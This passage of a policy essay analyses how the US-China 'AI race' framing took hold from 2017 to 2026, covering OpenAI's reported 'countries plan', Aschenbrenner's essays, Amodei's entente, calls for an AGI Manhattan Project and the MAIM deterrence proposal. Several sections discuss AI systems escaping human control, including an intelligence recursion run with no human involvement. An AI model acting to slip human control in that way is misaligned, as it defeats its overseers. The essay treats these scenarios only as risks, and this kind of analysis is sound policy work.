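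This argument doesn't depend on anyone building AGI, because even a gradual loss of military superiority would matter to Washington. The argument is weaker when it moves from China's ambitions to a lead that others could not reverse. If Horowitz was right that commercial AI spreads quickly, being second would be less harmful than the commissioners feared. They could reply that a country should prepare for the worse case, but the missile race of the 1950s shows that overestimating a rival is harmful too.

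Some commissioners also had commercial interests in the outcome. The commission recommended buying more commercial technology, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Their analysis may still be right, since people who build AI are well placed to judge it, but their interests are a good reason to check their claims about China against other evidence.

### OpenAI's "countries plan"

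OpenAI's early history is a more direct test of whether race talk can be self-serving. According to the April 2026 New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz, in 2017 the company's policy and ethics adviser, Page Hedley, presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed that the company instead make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Staff called this the "countries plan".

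Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to give the company money, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Even a government that didn't want to race would have to pay in case its rivals did, so OpenAI would have been creating the fear that made its product valuable.

OpenAI disputes this account, calling the description "ridiculous" and saying that staff had at most discussed, at a high level, frameworks that might encourage nations to cooperate. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* (2026) recounts that The New Yorker's reporters reviewed documents from the time and found that the plan was real and popular with executives. OpenAI dropped it some months later, after employees talked of quitting. The documents matter more than Clark's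 and Hedley's recollections, because neither is a neutral witness. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and Hedley later organised Not For Private Gain's campaign over OpenAI's restructuring.

From 2017, Altman also repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked for his source, he said, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* (2026).

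Altman did not invent China's ambition to lead in AI, which was set out in a public plan, but a secret crash programme to build AGI is a much larger claim. Such a programme would probably need central control of the country's computing power, and Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to establish it. This is only indirect evidence about 2017, but it fits the official's conclusion. In this episode, a company sought public money by describing a race it could not document, though others who warned about China were not necessarily doing the same.

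### What the cooperative proposals asked

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California. The participants drew up 23 principles for AI. One, titled "Race Avoidance", was that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another was that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director.

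The proposals of these years were addressed to different people:

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | Governments | Ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Asilomar principle, 2017 | AI developers | Cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018 | Researchers | Describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration |
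| Hogarth, 2018 | Governments | Move from national rivalry to treating AI as a global public good |
| Pascal and Hwang in Foreign Policy, 2019 | The United States and China | Hold a dialogue, and cooperate in some areas while competing in others |
| US commission, 2021 | The United States, Russia and China | Pledge that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons |

The Asilomar principle came closest to addressing the problem in the 2013 model, but it was easy to sign. It did not define corner-cutting, give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory, or set out what a careful team should do if another team cheated. OpenAI's assist clause the following year was more specific, but it bound only one company.

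A weapons ban would have put obligations on states, but it attracted limited support. By 13 April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Defense One (2018). Even if governments could agree on what to prohibit, according to the same article, a ban might come too late because the technology was in many respects already available. AI research was also open, collaborative and mostly private, which made it hard to stop the technology from spreading. The US commissioners opposed a ban because they doubted that Russia and China would honour one and saw no reliable way to check.

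The commission's nuclear pledge required much less. A government could keep its AI laboratories, its other weapons and its secrets. It would give up only the option of letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, and few leaders wanted that option. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision.

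## How did national security come to lead the argument between 2023 and 2025?

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched a competing AI company, xAI, the same year.

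At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI and the need to work together on them. The UK government (2023) called it a world-first agreement. The declaration put no limits on what anyone could build, but both main rivals, the United States and China, had accepted that the risks were a shared problem.

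The United States was already trying to hold China back. In October 2022, the Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some of the people behind the controls had long worried about AI risk. According to Transformer, they included Jason Matheny, who had worked on Schmidt's 2021 commission and at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2013 race model.

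After ChatGPT's release, more American officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Together, these beliefs support a national-security framing, which treats AI mainly as a contest between states for power and survival. If AGI arrived gradually and gave no permanent advantage, a country that fell a few months behind could catch up.

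### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. He compared the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

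Aschenbrenner expected China to compete hard once its leaders understood what AGI would mean. Chinese AI chips were two to three times worse value for money than Nvidia's. But in a decade China had added electricity capacity about equal to the United States' total, and he thought it could steal the algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American laboratories.

He also did not think a treaty would hold. In the 1980s, the superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained them little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that broke the treaty could gain that lead with one secret crash programme.

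Aschenbrenner therefore argued that a large lead would make safety possible. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety research at the critical moment and still be in front, while a country two months ahead could not. Once its victory was certain, the United States could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted safety rules. His argument fits the 2013 model with public information, in which a team with a larger lead takes more precautions. But the model leaves out the possibility that a state facing permanent defeat could attack, because its teams can only speed up or concede.

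Katzke and Futerman's reply, *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), builds on that possibility. If China thinks it is losing, it has a reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. If China thinks it could still win, it may hold back, but then the race is close and the United States has no time to spare for safety. The lead that would give the United States the most time for safety is also the one most likely to start a war. Secrecy might avoid the problem, but a project of that size would be hard to hide, and weak security would let China steal the results and keep pace.

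Attacking a nuclear power would also be extremely dangerous, so China might prefer to stay behind. Katzke and Futerman answer that China might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war. Their evidence includes a war game in which the runners-up regularly resorted to military conflict. A war game is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but Aschenbrenner himself expected the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous".

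### The entente and the problem of control

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar strategy with a larger role for allies. A coalition of democracies, or "entente", would develop AI quickly, restrict its adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same offer than to compete. In the terms of the 2013 model, Amodei wanted to widen the leader's margin first and reduce enmity afterwards.

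Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that an entente would almost guarantee that China raced too, and that developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He called this a "suicide race" because both sides would lose if either built AGI.

Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI, but he is more hopeful that they can avoid it. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how the estimated risk can change a country's decision. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. If it put the chance of losing control at 30%, it would hold back. The example treats China's 20% as fixed, but Tegmark thinks that American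 racing makes a Chinese effort more likely.

Tegmark wanted countries to press ahead with "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular goals. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and AGI would have to wait until its developers could give numerical guarantees of safety. His benchmarks included the limit for nuclear reactors, a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year. He expected countries to adopt such rules out of self-interest, without needing a treaty at first.

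But a country that restrains its own companies is still exposed to AGI built elsewhere. Self-interest would be enough to prevent that only if every government capable of building AGI already thought it probably couldn't be controlled. It has also become harder to say what counts as tool AI, as AI does more of the research that produces the next models.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a permanent body that advises Congress, proposed a government crash programme. All 12 members approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project top priority for defence supplies.

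The commissioners argued that China was trying to replace the United States as the leading global power and to dominate industries including AI and chips. They offered no comparable evidence that it was trying to build AGI. Their report of almost 800 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in connection with the recommendation. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nonetheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The proposal fitted the mood in Washington, where many in both parties wanted to outcompete China, according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

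Katzke and Futerman accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argued that this would make a race self-defeating even without the risk of war. A country that built a system able to defeat the strongest armed forces and then lost control of it would face a catastrophe. The advantage would also be decisive only if AI improved too fast for others to catch up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If the builders did keep control, a few people would hold overwhelming power at home, which would make a coup easier. Amodei later raised a related worry, writing that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

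Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Their text gives an example in which both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will hold back with probability p does better by holding back when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), which is true when p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

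That threshold is low because the reward for racing alone is small. A reward of 9 instead of 2 would raise the threshold to one-half, and a reward above 10 would make the contest a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a high figure for the reward, since he thinks a successful American project would protect democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Leonard Dung, makes the case for a low one, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits as well as underestimating its risks.

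States would still need a way to check on one another. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is doubtful if companies keep pursuing superintelligence with the same chips, data centres and models that serve ordinary customers.

### Washington in early 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to OpenAI's best public one and that anyone could download. On 21 January, Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI, an AI company and Pentagon contractor, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that began "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Two days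 later, Trump signed a new order making American dominance in AI official policy.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. R1 came out the same day Trump revoked the order, so it can't have been the reason for the decision. It showed that export controls had not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, though the controls may still have slowed them down.

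Biden's officials had used the race with China to justify withholding chips, but Sacks used it to justify selling them, because he defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. If AGI isn't close, the US has less reason to deny China chips and more reason to win customers abroad.

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The British government objected instead that the declaration was vague about global governance and did not address national security enough. The two refusals are therefore weaker evidence of a common turn against cooperation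 than they might seem.

### Who promoted the race, and was China running?

AI companies cited the race with China when lobbying in Washington, according to an investigation by Transformer. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China.

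Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said America wins by sharing its technology. Aschenbrenner had a financial stake too, through an investment fund he started shortly after publishing his essays, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

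Transformer collected examples rather than a systematic sample, so its investigation shows that companies found the argument useful, but not how much they changed policy with it. Lobbying for profit is also a poor explanation for the 2022 controls, which cost Nvidia sales. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder has financed RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that, by the article's account, helped shape Biden's policy.

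The United States and China would have been rivals even without the lobbying. China had subsidised its chip and AI industries, wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was holding large military exercises around Taiwan. An American government could reasonably want to stay ahead for those reasons alone, but these facts don't show that China was racing to build AGI.

Most of the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government was not racing to build AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, is about using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Spending was also far lower in China than in the United States. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion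 into OpenAI.

However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. A secret programme would not appear in a public plan, and low spending may partly reflect the shortage of chips. Most likely, several Chinese companies were trying to build AGI without a state crash programme behind them. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would begin in earnest later, but it counts against the commission's proposal, because an American crash programme might persuade Beijing to start one.

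### The answer in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accepted the national-security framing but rejected the Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. His co-authors were less obvious critics of racing, since Eric Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission and Wang had called for victory in an "AI war" only six weeks earlier. They reject three strategies:

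| Strategy | What it involves | Why they think it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | No required tests, no chip controls, and open release of powerful models | Terrorists and hostile states get dangerous capabilities, and attackers often have the advantage over defenders |
| Voluntary moratorium | Developers stop when models show hazardous abilities | Armed forces want those abilities, and nobody can verify that a rival has stopped |
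| Monopoly | One government-led project seeks lasting dominance | Rivals won't wait to be dominated, and the project may lose control of its AI |

The monopoly strategy aims for one state's complete and lasting dominance over its rivals through AI. The most likely route is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. Even if 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that attempted this at full speed would probably lose control of the process.

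Their alternative has three parts. Deterrence is meant to stop the great powers from seeking a monopoly. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states by tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, protecting models from theft, and requiring safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness would let a country keep strengthening its economy and armed forces with AI, and make more chips at home so that it relies less on Taiwan.

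Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for a strategic monopoly. A state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could either dominate them or lose control of a system that endangers everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. The largest AI projects are hard to hide and harder to protect, so a state should expect sabotage and not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists. They want states to make it safer by explaining what would provoke them, keeping large data centres away from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

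The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM they threaten to act before a rival's AI project succeeds. Like Katzke and Futerman's treaty, MAIM requires states to see what their rivals are building and to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI.

### Objections to MAIM

Several critics said MAIM lacks clear red lines. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most projections say this would take months to years, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits. They added that deterrence can work without exact thresholds.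 The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

The comparison with the grid is imperfect because everyone can see a blackout, whereas companies are automating their research gradually and in private. Outsiders may not know when humans have stopped playing a meaningful part. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised this problem and warned that a sudden advance could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. But under MAIM, a mistaken judgement could lead to an attack.

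Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND feared that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks and escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the real aggression is a bid for total dominance, and that agreeing on steps of escalation is safer than improvising them. Such agreements may be hard to keep in a wider crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

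Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. For example, if a project costs 1 and success is worth 20, a 90% chance of sabotage still leaves an expected return of 2, and the attempt is a bad bet only if the chance is above 95%. Hendrycks and Khoja pointed out that a determined state would also have to pay for protection and face further escalation. If this raised the total cost to 5, the threshold would fall to 75%. They added that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a project, by pushing the state towards less dangerous methods.

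### Relations between Washington and Beijing

In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's view, but it fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race can push safety aside.

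At a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives criticised him for it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Within about a week of the panel, though, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead.
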